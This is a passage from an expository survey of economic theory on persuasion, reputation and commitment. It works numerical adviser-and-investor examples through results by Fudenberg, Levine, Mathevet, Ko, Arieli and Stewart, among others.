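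Suppose his reputation is 0.5, and investors expect an uncommitted adviser to recommend 43 percent of bad ventures. If he admits that a venture is bad, his reputation rises to 0.58. If he recommends it and it fails, his reputation falls to 0.32. A better reputation raises his future payoff because investors trust him more, so he can be indifferent between lying and telling the truth without investors having to ignore him. In the model without types, a lie could lower his future payoff only if investors stopped listening. Here, he can build his reputation by being honest and use it up later by lying.

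This mechanism works best at intermediate reputations. An adviser with a very high reputation recommends everything, and investors still follow him. An adviser with a very low reputation has so little to lose that investors must sometimes punish him by ignoring him, as before. The very high and very low ranges both shrink as the adviser becomes more patient.

By an older theorem of Fudenberg and Levine, a very patient adviser earns in every equilibrium at least about as much as the committed type would earn if investors fully trusted that type. A type who recommends 20 percent of bad ventures would earn 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A type who recommends 42 percent would earn 0.594, so a patient adviser can earn close to 0.6 if investors think such a type is possible.

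In the equilibrium that is best for him, a patient adviser earns more than 0.44 even with the 20 percent type. The formula of Mathevet and colleagues gives him about 0.51. They find that he recommends close to 3/7 of bad ventures at almost every reputation, whichever type he imitates. If he instead recommended 31 percent of them, his record would fit a 20 percent type and a 43 percent type equally well, so his reputation would stay about the same. He is indifferent at every step, so this would earn him 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.31, the same as his actual strategy.

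He actually lies more often, so his reputation slowly runs down, and in the very long run he earns no more than 0.3 per period. If the committed type's rate of lying is close to the ideal 3/7, this takes so long that it hardly matters to a patient adviser. But for any given discount factor, the type can be too close to the ideal. The committed and uncommitted advisers then behave so similarly that a period of honesty barely improves the uncommitted adviser's reputation, and he again earns little more than 0.3 unless his reputation is already extremely high. In one computed example, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the sender did better at most reputations with a type who lied in 20 percent of bad cases than with one who lied in 30 percent.

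Mathevet and colleagues assume in their proofs that a better reputation raises the sender's best payoff. They cannot derive this, but it held at every combination of parameters for which they computed the payoff. Their model also needs investors who think an adviser might follow a lottery against his own interest.

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a reputation for keeping promises instead. Each period, a firm privately learns its costs, announces the quality it will deliver, and then chooses the quality it actually delivers. The honest type chooses its announcements freely but keeps its word whenever it can. Customers see only the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past.

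A patient firm can then secure its best commitment payoff in every equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, every possible set of actions, including each single action, must sometimes be all the firm has available, as when a contractor falls ill and cannot do good work. Second, when the firm makes a promise, it must nearly always know which actions it will be able to take. The first condition ensures that an honest firm sometimes makes each possible promise, so customers can't dismiss any promise as one that only an untrustworthy firm would make. If they doubt a promise, they must expect an untrustworthy firm to break it, so keeping it improves the firm's reputation.

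As with the review aggregator, it helps that customers see only part of the record. If they could see all past promises and actions, the firm would also have to make the promises an honest firm would make, and the result could fail. The theorem guarantees the firm the best payoff available without lotteries, so it does not give the adviser his 3/7. Fudenberg and colleagues also note that a reputation for reporting the state truthfully does not by itself guarantee the commitment payoff.

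### Receivers who stop believing the rule

Commitment may not be enough if receivers doubt it. In Ko (2025), *Persuasion in the Long Run*, the sender announces a rule and always follows it, but receivers wonder whether his messages mean anything. They compare his rule with an alternative in which the same messages come just as often but at random. They stop believing him once the record is more than α times as likely under the alternative as under his rule.

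The adviser's rule produces "invest" 60 percent of the time. An investment succeeds with probability 0.3 per period under his rule and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 under the alternative, so each success multiplies the ratio by 0.6. An investment fails with probability 0.3 under his rule and 0.42 under the alternative, so each failure multiplies it by 1.4. The ratio doesn't change when the investor stays out, because nobody learns how the venture turned out. Once investors stop believing the adviser, they never trust him again, because they stop investing and so get no new evidence.

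If α is below 1.4, trust ends if the first investment fails. Since half of the investments fail, trust survives with probability less than 0.5, and in the long run the adviser earns less than 0.3 on average. A patient adviser then does better by always telling the truth. He earns 0.3 in every period, and investors never have a reason to doubt him, since no venture he recommends fails. In Ko's simulations with α = 1.39, trust in the one-shot rule survived with probability 0.32, so the adviser earned 0.19 per period on average. Full disclosure remained better until α reached a threshold between 1.6 and 1.7.

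With more patient investors, the adviser earns more with the one-shot rule. Successes and failures are equally likely, so the ratio stays the same on average, and the probability that it ever exceeds α is at most 1/α. If investors stop trusting him only when the alternative is ten times as likely, they keep their trust with probability at least 0.9, and he earns at least 0.54. At lower thresholds, he may do best with a rule in between, such as one that sometimes tells investors a venture is certainly good. Those ventures never fail, and each one strengthens investors' trust.

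Ko shows that the one-shot rule is safe at any threshold if the action the sender wants hides the state. Suppose a traffic authority puts up a warning sign whenever the police are checking speeds and on 3/7 of the occasions when they are not. Drivers who see the sign slow down and never learn whether the police were there. Drivers speed when they see no sign, and they are never caught because the sign is always up when the police are checking. The record can therefore never contain evidence against the authority, and the one-shot rule is optimal at every discount factor.

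The rule also wins for a patient sender if receivers learn the state whatever they do. If investors could see how rejected ventures turned out, they might lose faith in the adviser for a while, but they would come back once they noticed that every venture he warned against was bad. These results depend on which alternative receivers have in mind. Ko's receivers consider only the possibility that messages are meaningless, and receivers who suspected the adviser of simply recommending too many bad ventures might react differently.

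### Evidence instead of a record

A sender who can prove what he found may not need a reputation. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender who meets a receiver once, secretly runs as many tests as he can and shows her whichever results he likes. He can't forge a result, but she doesn't know how many tests he could run.

Suppose the adviser can run one test or two, with equal probability. He uses a test that always approves good ventures and approves 32 percent of bad ones. He runs it as often as he can and shows the investor one approval if he gets any. If she knew he had run only one test, an approval would raise her belief that the venture is good from 0.3 to 0.57. Because he may have hidden a failed test, her belief rises only to 0.5, and she invests. A bad venture gets at least one approval with probability 3/7, so he earns the full 0.6.

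Arieli and Stewart prove that this works in general if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response to unexpected evidence that is bad enough for the sender. But in Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the sender commits to one public test and can then run more in secret. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more tests the sender can run, and the sender would gain from hiding results after the best public test, the sender cannot reach the commitment payoff in any equilibrium.
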